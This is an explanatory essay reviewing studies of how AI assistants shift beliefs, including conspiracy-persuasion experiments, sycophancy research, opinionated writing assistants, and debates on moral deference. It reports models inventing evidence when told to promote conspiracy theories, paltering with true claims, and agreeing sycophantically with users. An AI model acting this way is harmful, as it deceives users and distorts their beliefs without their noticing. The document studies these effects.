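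The test gives the wrong result when someone reacts to who chose the reasons rather than how they were chosen. Suppose an assistant gives the resident all ten considerations, and she later hears that a bus company funded the assistant. She may drop her view in disgust even though the assistant left nothing out. A campaigner could exploit this by spreading stories about who funds the advisers who disagree with him.

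### Meeting evidence against it

A view that no evidence could weaken is a bad sign, but a good view may need to weaken only slightly when counterevidence arrives. If the resident has heard the seven points for the charge and then hears the three against, her confidence should fall from 99% to 94%. Her neighbour might think she is stubborn for moving so little. He might praise her open mind if she stopped supporting the charge altogether, even though stopping would be the bigger mistake.

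Even firm beliefs can respond to evidence. In *Just the Facts*, people's confidence in their conspiracy theory fell by 10.9 points, from an average of about 82 out of 100, when the model used evidence. It fell by only 3.8 points when the researchers told the model to persuade people without evidence or reasoned argument.

A person can be willing to give up a belief when shown evidence against it and still have been steered into it. If an assistant invents a traffic study and the resident's neighbour shows her that it doesn't exist, she may drop the claim at once. Her belief passes the test, but the assistant still deceived her, and without the neighbour she would have gone on believing it. Something similar happened to people in experiments on whether AI can spread conspiracy theories as effectively as it corrects them.

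### Arguing for conspiracy theories as well as against them

These experiments grew out of a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand. People described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it, and a model replied with evidence aimed at those reasons. Many became less confident in the theory, and the effect lasted for weeks. This surprised researchers who had assumed that evidence rarely persuades conspiracy believers. It also raised the question of whether the same method would work as well to persuade people of a falsehood.

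*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans in four experiments. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as the claim that governments spray chemicals from aircraft, and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who rated it between 25 and 75, and randomly assigned each of them to a model that argued for the theory or one that argued against it. They let the model make up evidence in every experiment except the third.

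| Experiment | Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1,092 people) | GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points |
| 2 (814 people) | Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| 3 (818 people) | Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| 4 (1,272 people, including a GPT-5.2 group) | Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
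| | Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

In the first experiment, the model moved people about as far towards the conspiracy theory as away from it, and the small difference could be chance. In the second, OpenAI's ordinary safeguards made little difference, and GPT-4o argued for the theory in 97% of the conversations in which the researchers asked it to. An automated check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, yet on average the model was not clearly more persuasive when it argued for the truth.

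These conversations clearly fail the truth-sensitivity test, because the researchers' instructions determined which way people's beliefs moved. Strictly speaking, the debunking conversations fail it too. The researchers told the model to argue against whichever theory the person named, so it would have argued against the 2% that were true. People came away with more accurate beliefs because nearly all the theories were false, not because the model had assessed whether they were true.

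The averages do hide one advantage of true arguments. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory changed their belief by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Hearing the true case against the theory more often led people to give it up, while the false case for it more often persuaded them that it might be true. The study had no group that went without a persuasive conversation, but earlier studies of this kind found almost no change in such groups.

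People wouldn't have known from their impressions of the model that it was misleading them. Their trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after the model misled them, and by 0.37 after it argued against the theory. They also rated the misleading model's arguments as stronger and more informative. The difference in trust is small, and people may simply have enjoyed hearing support for a theory they already half believed. The paper is also inconsistent. In its pooled analysis of all four experiments, ratings were better and trust was higher after debunking, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

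Afterwards, the researchers told people that the AI had probably given them false information, and had them talk to a second model that rebutted the false claims. This lowered belief by 19.2 points in the first experiment, to 5.8 points below its starting level. In the second experiment, belief ended 3.2 points below its starting level. So people responded to counter-evidence, even though the AI had planted the belief only minutes before.

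The corrections worked encouragingly well, but they were unusually good. People got them immediately, from a model that was given the whole conversation and the first model's secret instructions. Someone who hears an invented claim from an assistant at home will probably get no correction.

### What an instruction to be accurate can do

In the third experiment, the researchers no longer allowed GPT-4o to invent evidence and told it that it must always use accurate and truthful arguments. Its ability to promote conspiracy theories fell by about two-thirds, while its ability to debunk them hardly changed. Of the claims it used to support the conspiracy theories, 5.9% were false, down from 22.8% in the second experiment.

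Part of the explanation is that the model didn't try to promote the theory in 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. The researchers read some of them and found that the model had often begun with accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Where the model did argue for the theory, it was still only 64% as effective as in the second experiment. The instruction to use true claims seems to have made the conversations partly truth-sensitive, because it is harder to argue for something false with true claims.

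The comparison between experiments is weaker than a randomised one because Costello and colleagues recruited separate groups of people. Those in the third experiment were about 11 years younger on average than those in the second. Age didn't reliably predict how far people moved, so it probably doesn't explain the difference in results. Within the third experiment, which randomly assigned people to hear one side or the other, debunking the theory was clearly more effective than promoting it.

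Even so, belief in the theories rose by 4.6 points. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief also rose, by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the first three experiments. The researchers call this paltering, using true statements to create a false impression. A model might mention a real government secret from the 1960s and let the listener conclude that the government is probably hiding this too.

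The resident who heard three true points against the charge was in much the same position. An instruction to be accurate applies to each claim separately, and all three points would have met it. To catch the problem, the instruction would also have to cover what the model leaves out, for example by requiring it to give the strongest evidence on the other side. The researchers didn't test an instruction like that.

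In the fourth experiment, GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote conspiracy theories, even though it was allowed to make things up. It tried in 21.4% of conversations, declined in 15.6%, and argued against the theory in 62.5%. People who talked to it when it was supposed to promote their theory ended up believing the theory 14 points less. Only 3.6% of its claims in those conversations were false, compared with 40.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, 82.1% for Grok 4 and 88.6% for Gemini 3 Pro.

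So a developer can build a capable model that resists this kind of instruction, but three of the four developers in the experiment hadn't, and later models may behave differently. Refusing is also easiest when a claim is well known to be false. If the council asked a model to make the case for a £5 charge, the model could do so without saying anything false, and it would have no obvious reason to refuse.

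People in this experiment also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the share who would publicly support the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would publicly oppose it rose by 22.2. Promoting the theory had much less effect. Support rose by less than 9 points even after conversations with Claude or Grok, and these increases were of borderline statistical significance. People may be more careful about what they say in public because being wrong there can embarrass them. The resident votes in secret, so she may be less careful in a referendum.

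### More claims than a listener can check

Across the first three conspiracy experiments, the model made an average of 35 claims per conversation. Conversations typically lasted five to six minutes, so people saw a new claim about every nine seconds. With standard GPT-4o, they had about 1,250 words to read, which would take most readers around five minutes and leave almost no time to consider whether the claims were true.

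Only 12 or 13 of those claims were concrete and relevant enough to check. At two minutes each, checking them all would take about 25 minutes, several times as long as the conversation. Most people would check one or two at most. Suppose 3 of 13 claims are false, which is close to the rate in the first experiment when the model was promoting a theory. Someone who checks two claims at random will miss all three false ones 58% of the time, and may trust the rest more because those two were true. Checking claims also doesn't reveal what the model left out.

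These models seem to be persuasive in large part because of the number of claims they make. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied this with 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They told the models to use one of eight strategies, including telling stories, appealing to people's moral values and giving facts and evidence. Facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Giving the model information about the person added less than half a point on average. Across the strategies, each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

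The models' claims were mostly accurate, with 81% passing an automated fact-check. But the instruction to use facts and evidence made some of the most persuasive models less accurate. For a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate with that instruction and 78% without it. The false claims don't seem to explain why people were persuaded. When the researchers told another model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Perhaps a model that has to produce more facts runs out of good ones and starts adding bad ones, without the listener being able to tell when this happens.

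In a second project, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, as well as professional fundraisers and ordinary members of the public. The 6,923 people they tried to persuade discussed a political issue or a charity by text, without knowing whether they were talking to a person or an AI. Ordinary people moved opinion by 4.7 percentage points compared with a chat about a neutral topic. The fundraisers moved it by 6.9, the debaters by 8.3 and the AI models by about 14.

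The debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and stood to win up to £1,000. The gap narrowed only slightly after 43 of them practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. In another experiment, the AI persuaded people to give an extra 21p of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, compared with 7p for fundraisers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

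The AI had been writing 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. This is the best evidence that the AI's advantage came from how much it could say in the time available, but the experiment limited length and speed together, so it can't show which mattered more.

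*Just the Facts* gives a reason for caution about both. When the researchers asked the model for the shortest replies that would still persuade, it wrote about half as much and made 17.7 claims per conversation instead of 26.2. Belief in the conspiracy theories fell by 13.8 points, compared with 10.9 for the longer replies, but the difference could be due to chance. A few strong rebuttals may account for most of the persuasion when a theory is clearly false. Or 18 claims may already be more than most people can weigh, so adding more makes little difference.

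Listeners in the 2026 experiments were very bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether listeners thought the persuader had lied or made things up. Listeners' sense of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones.

A fast adviser can still be honest. A good tutor also answers quickly and knows many facts, and slowing one down would waste the resident's time. Speed matters because AI has made it very easy to produce a plausible claim, while checking one takes her about as long as it always did. Each of the five tests takes longer than the conversation that changed her mind. Campaigners take days to answer each other's leaflets, but she can reach 80% confidence in an hour. She gets to a better view sooner if the assistant is truth-sensitive, but if it isn't, she has lost the delay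 that used to give her a chance to find that out.

She could still check afterwards and change her mind again. The effects also fade. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted listeners again five to ten months later and found that the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' had shrunk from 7.3 to a level they could no longer detect. The AI's effect faded no faster than the humans', although the researchers had suspected that people who had little time to argue back would hold their new opinions less firmly. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. The resident talked to her assistant one evening before the vote, so most of the effect would probably remain when she filled in her ballot.

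## How everyday assistants shift beliefs

In the experiments on conspiracy theories and politics, researchers told the model which side to argue for. Most people use an assistant with no instructions to persuade them, but it can still change what they believe. It may agree too readily with views they already hold. If they ask for help with a letter, it may suggest opinions along with the wording. And if its answers lean slightly to one side, everyone who uses it is exposed to the same bias.

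### How ratings reward agreement

Suppose the resident had first told the assistant that she thought the charge was unfair. It could have given her the best evidence on both sides, or five reasons why she was right. She would probably have preferred the five reasons, which is a problem for developers who train models on people's ratings.

The developer trains a second model, called a preference model, to predict which of two answers raters will choose, then uses its predictions as the reward when training the assistant. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) note that developers now also train on examples generated from written guidelines, but that human feedback still plays a central part.

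A slight preference among raters can become a strong habit in the assistant. Suppose they choose the more agreeable of two equally good answers 55% of the time. In the simplest mathematical version of this training, the odds that the assistant gives the agreeable answer are multiplied by

(0.55 / 0.45)^(1/β),

where β sets how heavily the developer penalises the assistant for departing from its earlier behaviour. If β is 0.1, this comes to about 7.4, so an assistant that used to agree half the time will now agree 88% of the time. I.e. nobody has to want a sycophantic assistant in order to get one. These figures are invented, and real training is messier.

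People seem to like agreement. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found in experiments on personal advice that people rated sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher for quality and were 13% more likely to say they would come back. Sharma and colleagues, half of them at Anthropic, found that users of Anthropic's assistant Claude gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, values or actions. But of 1.5 million conversations, fewer than one in a thousand had a severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality.

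Some current models often agree with users without being told to. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested GPT-5.4-mini on questions with two possible answers, after a simulated user had given an opinion. It chose the user's answer 72% to 80% of the time, whereas an impartial model would have averaged about 50%. They also asked it for feedback on poems, arguments and mathematical work. When the user said she really liked the piece, the feedback became more positive in about 95% of the comparisons that showed a difference.

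### Why agreement misleads a careful reasoner

Agreement from an independent adviser who is right 80% of the time multiplies the odds by 4, but agreement from one who always agrees should leave them unchanged. Suppose the resident is 60% confident that the charge is unfair, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, and she puts three versions of her argument to an assistant that agrees each time. If she wrongly counts these as three independent opinions, her odds become

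1.5 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 96 to 1,

which is 99%. If she had started out 60% confident that the charge was fair, the same assistant would have taken her to 99% confidence in that.

Real models disagree some of the time. Suppose one agrees automatically in half of its replies and gives an honest opinion, right 80% of the time, in the other half. It will agree with her 90% of the time when she is right and 60% of the time when she is wrong, so each agreement should multiply her odds by only 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Three agreements would raise her confidence from 60% to 84% if they were independent. A disagreement should still divide her odds by 4, because it can only come from the honest half of the replies.

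Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, proved a more general result about a model in which a person tells a chatbot which hypothesis she favours, and it replies with examples chosen as if that hypothesis were true. She treats the examples as a fair sample and updates by Bayes' rule. Across many such people, the average belief after updating is exactly the same as before.

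Suppose each resident in a large group is 60% confident that the charge would shorten the queues. When they talk to the chatbot, 60% of them say that it would and 40% say that it wouldn't. The chatbot gives each of them one piece of evidence, which supports the view they stated 80% of the time. As a result, 56% hear evidence for the charge and rise to 86% confidence, while 44% hear evidence against it and fall to 27%. The average is still 60%. An honest source, whose evidence pointed to the truth 80% of the time, would have moved the average to 74% if the charge works and to 39% if it doesn't. The residents' individual views have shifted a good deal, but as a group they have learned nothing about whether the charge works. Anyone who keeps stating the same view will keep getting support for it and become more certain.

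### Simulated delusions

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner et al., 2026) simulated how far chatbots could shift a user's beliefs, to help explain cases like that of Eugene Torres. Torres, an accountant, started using a chatbot for office work in 2025 and within weeks believed he was trapped in a false universe. The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 cases of people who became confident in outlandish beliefs after long conversations with chatbots.

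The simulated user starts out 50% confident in each answer to a yes-or-no question. In each of 100 rounds, she states an opinion, and the more confident she is in an answer, the more likely she is to state it. The chatbot then has two new pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth. When impartial, it picks one at random and reports it accurately. When sycophantic, it says whatever will most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to make something up.

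Users who assumed the chatbot was impartial almost never became 99% sure of the wrong answer when it really was impartial. When it was sycophantic in every round, half of them did. Even when it was sycophantic in only a tenth of rounds, clearly more users became that sure of the wrong answer than with the impartial chatbot.

Chandra and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to limit the chatbot to real evidence but let it choose which piece to report. This helped, but some users still became deluded. The second, which helped a lot, was to tell users that the chatbot might be sycophantic and have them estimate how sycophantic it was from its replies. Among chatbots that made things up, moderately sycophantic ones put these informed users at most risk, because users soon noticed extreme sycophancy and discounted it. But a chatbot that kept to real evidence misled informed users more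 often, probably because its sycophancy was harder to detect.

The term "ideal Bayesians" in the title needs some qualification, because the unsuspecting user reasons perfectly but from a false belief about the chatbot. The informed user is closer to ideal, and there is a mathematical limit on how often she can be misled. If she starts at 50% confidence and her assumptions about the chatbot are right, she can reach 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most about one in 99 conversations, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she thinks possible. This is a small risk for one person, but Chandra and colleagues point out that small risks matter when a billion people use chatbots.

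It is also unclear how often real models are sycophantic in harmful ways. Chandra and colleagues take a rough sycophancy rate of 50% to 70% from a 2025 study by Fanous and others. According to Batista and Griffiths, models in that study gave up a correct answer for an incorrect one in 14.7% of cases, so harmful agreement may be much less common. The simulated user also never talks to anyone else, and talking to other people would probably protect most real users.

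### Looking for a rule with ChatGPT

Batista and Griffiths tested their account on 557 people with a well-known puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them. Many people guess something like "each number goes up by two", but the actual rule was that all three numbers had to be even. Over three rounds, participants told a chatbot their current guess and how confident they were, and it showed them another set of numbers that fitted the rule.

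A person who has guessed "up by two" learns nothing from 8-10-12, which fits both her guess and the real rule. She learns more from 2-8-14, which fits only the real one. The researchers told the chatbot, based on GPT-5.1, to choose examples in different ways, and gave one version no instructions about how to choose them:

| Examples shown | Found the rule | Change in confidence (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
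| Even numbers from a random list | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Numbers that broke the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Numbers that fitted the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Whatever GPT-5.1 chose by default | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who used the default chatbot did about as badly as those whose chatbot was instructed to confirm their guesses, and they also became more confident. For another group, the researchers told the chatbot to be enthusiastic and make people feel intelligent, but not how to choose its example numbers. In this group, 11.8% found the rule. The praise may therefore matter less than the choice of examples, and an assistant with a neutral tone could have the same effect.

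More people dropped out of the random group than out of the others, and those who stayed may have been better at puzzles. But even if everyone who dropped out would have failed, about a quarter of the group would still have found the rule. A bigger doubt is whether we can learn much about politics from a five-minute number game, since people have stronger views on politics and have already heard some of the other side.

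### Advice about quarrels

Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all of these posters were, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases on average. Naveed and Fain used descriptions of the same quarrel from each side. In about a quarter of the quarrels, GPT-5.4-mini told both parties that they weren't in the wrong.

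In the most realistic of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a model over eight rounds. One version of the model endorsed what they had done and the other disapproved. Afterwards, people who had talked to the endorsing version rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than the other group did, and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise mend things. When asked to write a letter to the other person in the quarrel, 50% of them apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had talked to the disapproving version.

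Cheng and colleagues didn't test a neutral version, so these figures don't show how much of the difference came from praise and how much from criticism. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a sycophantic assistant with a neutral one in a study of 1,099 people discussing conflicts. After one conversation, the sycophantic assistant hadn't made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Perhaps the disapproving version caused most of the difference in the earlier experiment. However, Cheng and colleagues say they left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval. If so, the two assistants in the later study may not have seemed very different to the people using them.

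Someone with a sycophantic assistant misses out on disagreement, even if the assistant's praise never changes her mind. If she was in the wrong, she may have needed that disagreement.

### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran the longest experiment of this kind. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no AI. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting their sleep. The researchers picked situations where the person might be making a mistake, so that agreement could do harm.

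All three assistants used GPT-4o. The neutral one was hard to make because GPT-4o tended to validate people even without instructions to. The researchers had to run each reply through the model a second time to remove the affirming language.

People with the sycophantic assistant felt more certain of their views than those with the challenging one, but no more certain than those with the neutral one. Their certainty stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks, with no sign of the runaway confidence in Chandra and colleagues' simulations. They also showed no loss of intellectual humility and didn't rate themselves higher relative to the average person. However, these were ordinary adults in scheduled conversations, and the assistant forgot each conversation when it ended, so the experiment provides little evidence about somebody like Torres.

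The assistant did affect whom people wanted to consult. Both groups still preferred friends and family to the AI, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, among people who used the sycophantic assistant than among those who used the neutral one. The people who used the sycophantic assistant were also less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), although they spent as much time with other people. Both differences are small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation.

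In another experiment, people who had just discussed a problem with a sycophantic assistant were more likely to feel they had talked about it enough than people who had used a neutral one. This may matter more than any direct effect on certainty, because people who feel they have talked enough won't hear what their friends think, and friends are more independent advisers than an assistant that repeats one's own view. If the resident's sister runs a shop in the city centre, the resident needs to hear her view before voting.

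### Writing with an opinionated assistant

People also use models to write, and may not think of this as asking for advice. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them wrote with an assistant that was set up to suggest text favouring one side. The assistant changed both the opinions in the posts, as rated by 500 independent judges, and the opinions the writers gave in a survey afterwards.

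Accepting suggested sentences to save typing wouldn't alone explain why people answer a survey differently after they stop using the assistant. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation from a study of people writing with an opinionated assistant. Participants stopped searching their memories for ideas and instead evaluated and developed the ones the assistant suggested.

Suppose the resident starts a letter to the council about the charge. On her own, she might think of the cleaner whose shift starts before the first bus. But the assistant suggests a sentence about less pollution near schools. The sentence is true and well put, so she keeps it, writes a paragraph around it, and never gets to the cleaner. Nobody has argued with her, but she has spent ten minutes arguing one side in her own words, and by the end it probably feels like her own opinion.

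AI suggestions seem to influence opinions more when they are a whole paragraph long, according to *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), which reviews earlier experiments. Even the short suggestions of predictive text can affect what people write. In experiments by Arnold and others, people wrote more positive reviews when the predictions leaned positive, and more negative ones when the predictions leaned negative.

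Sterling Williams-Ceci, Maurice Jakesch and others later reported similar shifts in attitude on several political issues, in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (2024). Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't reduce the effect. Showing people a chatbot's instructions did halve its influence in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, but that chatbot was openly making an argument, so people who knew its purpose could argue back. An autocomplete suggestion is harder to argue with because it becomes part of the writer's own sentence. People also react differently when they notice that a chatbot is sycophantic. Chandra and colleagues cite several studies in which some users who noticed became sceptical of the chatbot, while others decided they didn't mind.

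A writing assistant may also mislead readers about the writer's views, even if it hasn't changed those views. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) treats this as a separate problem. A councillor who receives 500 letters about the charge, many written with the same assistant, could easily get the wrong idea of what residents think.

### Default leanings and operators' instructions

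Jakesch and colleagues deliberately made the assistant in their experiment opinionated, but ordinary models can have leanings too. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Shibani Santurkar, Esin Durmus and others asked several models questions from American opinion polls. The answers matched the views of some groups much better than others, and some models trained on human feedback leaned left. Developers have since replaced all of those models, so the study is better evidence that models can lean than of which way current models lean.

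Models from different developers also behave differently by default. For example, GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote conspiracy theories, while competing models mostly complied. Users don't choose these defaults, and most probably don't know about them.

Operators can then change a model's behaviour with a few lines of text. Naveed and Fain gave GPT-5.4-mini three different system prompts, and also tested it with none:

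| Instructions | Told both sides of a quarrel they weren't in the wrong | Right answers after repeated pressure | Right answers on a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 19% | 82% | 53% |
| None | 25% | 60% | 54% |
| Be supportive, and disagree gently | 41% | 45% | 54% |
| Put agreement before accuracy | 63% | 9% | 54% |

The last column hardly changes, so an official who checked the council's assistant with an ordinary exam would find nothing wrong with it, even if it abandoned nearly every correct answer as soon as a resident disagreed.

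Users might not notice either. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss three policies, such as a four-day working week, with one of these versions. People rated the version told to put agreement first about as highly as the default one for trust, respect and satisfaction. They liked the version told to put accuracy first the least, so an operator who went by customer satisfaction would have no reason to choose it. Its lower ratings may have been due to its tone rather than its disagreement with people.

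Compared with people who used the default model, those who used the accurate version moved about a third of a point towards disagreeing with the policies, even though its instructions didn't tell it to oppose a four-day week or any other proposal. All three topics were proposals for change, and an assistant that looks for problems in what people say may find more of them in a proposal than in leaving things alone. If the council gave its assistant this instruction, even with good intentions, it might lose some votes.

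Instructions can also be crude enough for everyone to notice. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and the company blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. Users spotted this quickly because the replies were absurd. An instruction to mention shopkeepers a little less often would have been much harder to spot.

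### When a whole city has the same adviser

A model's slight lean has more effect when many people use the same model, because it pushes them all in the same direction. If 40,000 voters discuss the charge with one model, and its lean gets 3% of them to switch from no to yes, 1,200 votes move from one side to the other and the margin changes by 2,400. If the 40,000 had talked to their friends instead, and 1,200 had switched at random in one direction or the other, most of the switches would have cancelled out and the margin would typically have changed by about 70 votes.

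These numbers are made up, and I don't know of an election where anyone has measured such an effect. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found that people in the three-week study asked for more verdicts when their assistant was biased towards a particular stance. They warn that shared advisers could make people's judgements more alike and give AI companies more influence over them, but they didn't measure either effect.

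There is some direct evidence about writing. *When Stereotypes GTG* describes a study by Padmakumar and He in which essays written with a model became more or less alike depending on how varied its suggestions were. It also reports that Indian authors who wrote with an AI described Indian festivals and foods in more generic or exotic terms. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) is about the same tendency. When essays are more alike, readers come across a narrower range of ideas, though the similarity doesn't prove that the writers now think alike.

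Sycophancy should have the opposite effect on a city. An assistant that agrees with everyone tells drivers that the charge is unfair and cyclists that it is overdue, so the two groups end up further apart and more confident. In Chandra and colleagues' simulations, users who all started at 50% split into two groups, each nearly certain of a different answer. I suspect that sycophancy matters most for people who already have an opinion. Undecided people, whom a referendum campaign most wants to reach, give the model nothing to agree with, so its own lean probably matters most for them.

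### How much this matters

A sceptic could accept all of these findings and still not be very worried. In Naveed and Fain's study, people changed their opinion ratings in 36% to 39% of discussions, whichever version they talked to, and average confidence rose by similar amounts across versions. In the three-week study, the sycophantic assistant didn't make people more certain than the neutral one, and the effects it did have were small. Most of the other experiments lasted a single session and used paid participants. The sceptic could also point out that friends flatter people.

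I think this is right about the effect of ordinary sycophancy on most individuals, at least over a few weeks. There is still some reason to worry about confidence, since people's confidence fell in 14% of discussions with the accurate version and 4% with the default one. We would expect this if the default model was preventing some healthy doubts. But each group had only about 50 people, and the overall difference between the four groups was just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests.

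The sceptic's argument is weaker for defaults. An effect too small to matter to the resident can still change the result of a close vote if it pushes 40,000 people the same way. Small studies are bad at detecting effects of that size, so it isn't very reassuring that they found none. We also can't learn much from three-week studies about people who will use an assistant for years, especially one that remembers them.

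People can leave an assistant that is slanted or tells them only what they want to hear, but this may not make companies compete on honesty, because many people prefer a sycophantic assistant. In a rough test of this, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try the sycophantic, neutral and challenging assistants, without labels, and choose which one to keep talking to. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6%. They mostly didn't claim that its advice was better, and were more likely to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to.

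## Personal and moral questions

If the city adopts the charge, the resident will find out within a year or two whether the queues got shorter. But she may ask the assistant whether she should leave her job, whether a friend has treated her badly, or what she ought to care about most. Later events will not settle most of these questions, so neither she nor anyone else can easily tell when she is relying on the assistant too much.

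### Advice that nobody can mark

Researchers can measure over-reliance on AI with questions that have known answers, but a question like "Should I leave my job?" has no known answer. Someone who leaves and does well still won't know how she would have done if she had stayed.

Parts of the question are factual. Suppose a new job would pay £6,000 a year less but give her five more hours a week with her children. Over 46 working weeks that comes to 230 hours, so she would give up about £26 for each extra hour. The model can do this sum and she can check it. But she has to decide whether an hour with her children is worth £26 to her. Advice to stay in her current job implies that it isn't, and if the model leaves out the £26 figure, she may not notice that this judgment has been made for her.

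A different problem arises when a model judges her friend, because it has only her account. She may leave out what she said first, and the friend isn't there to mention it.

Questions about her own values are probably the hardest, because the answers can change those values. If the model's answer is that she cares more about security than adventure, and she starts choosing accordingly, she may come to care more about security. She might then be pleased with the advice, but she would be judging it by values she got from it.

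*Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) cites research by Sachdeva and van Nuenen in which different models often disagreed about everyday moral dilemmas. The verdict on her friend may therefore depend on which app she opens. Asking a second model could at least warn her of this.

### The argument against moral deference

Some philosophers think people should make moral judgements for themselves even when they could get a correct answer from somebody else. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, gives the example of someone who wonders whether it is acceptable to eat meat. It seems fine for him to take a friend's word on whether animals can suffer, but odd for him to accept that eating them is wrong, and act on it, without asking her why. Hills calls a moral claim that comes without reasons "pure moral testimony".

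Two simple explanations of this oddity don't work very well. One is that there are no moral truths to learn, but then he should stop making moral judgements altogether, and the usual advice is that he should make up his own mind. The other is that moral experts are hard to identify, which is true, but he has no special reason to think he is an expert either. According to *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, Robert Hopkins accepts that people can gain moral knowledge from what others tell them, but thinks some further norm stops them from relying on it.

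Hills's own explanation draws on her account of understanding as a set of abilities, and goes roughly like this:

1. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can explain it and can work out what to think about similar acts.
2. People develop these abilities through practice, and nobody can usually pass them on by announcing the answer.
3. An act has moral worth only if the person does the right thing for the reasons that make it right.
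4. Someone who acts purely on another person's word is acting because of what that person said, and not for those reasons.
5. So deferring on moral questions usually falls short of the ideal, even when it leads to the right act.

The third step comes from Kant's comparison of two shopkeepers who give correct change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest. Only the first deserves moral credit. Hills adds a third who does so only because someone told him it was right. He means well, but he doesn't grasp what is wrong with cheating people. The resident would be in a similar position if she apologised to her friend only on the model's advice.

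Robert Howell, in his paper on "Google morals", locates the problem in a person's character instead. Someone who learns from others that she should help the needy may know that it is right and still feel no urge to do it. The belief may also have little connection with the rest of what she thinks. Hills replies that a person's own intuitions can be just as isolated, and that a correct belief adopted from someone else may be a first step towards understanding.

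### Replies to the argument

Other philosophers think the oddity has little to do with morality. Paulina Sliwa points out that some standard examples involve people who don't know basic moral truths, such as that killing innocent people is wrong. Their ignorance is alarming, but asking someone is a good way to fix it. Other examples, such as whether to eat meat, are so disputed that a reliable adviser would be hard to find. Asking can also suggest that a person wants to avoid responsibility. Where none of this applies, Sliwa sees nothing wrong with deferring.

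Julia Markovits objects to the fourth step. A patient who takes a medicine on a doctor's advice has a good reason to take it and acts for that reason. Perhaps someone who follows good moral advice likewise does the right thing for the right reason. Hills answers that this overlooks a difference between the doctor and the patient, since the doctor responds to the evidence about the medicine and the patient responds only to the doctor.

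Karen Jones's example of Peter is a hard case for opponents of moral deference. Peter sincerely wants to avoid sexism but is bad at recognising it. The women he lives with often call a man sexist for reasons that Peter can't see, and Jones thinks he should take their word for it. Hills accepts that people like Peter may do better to defer. She compares them to someone who can't stop at one glass of wine, and so shouldn't copy a temperate person who can.

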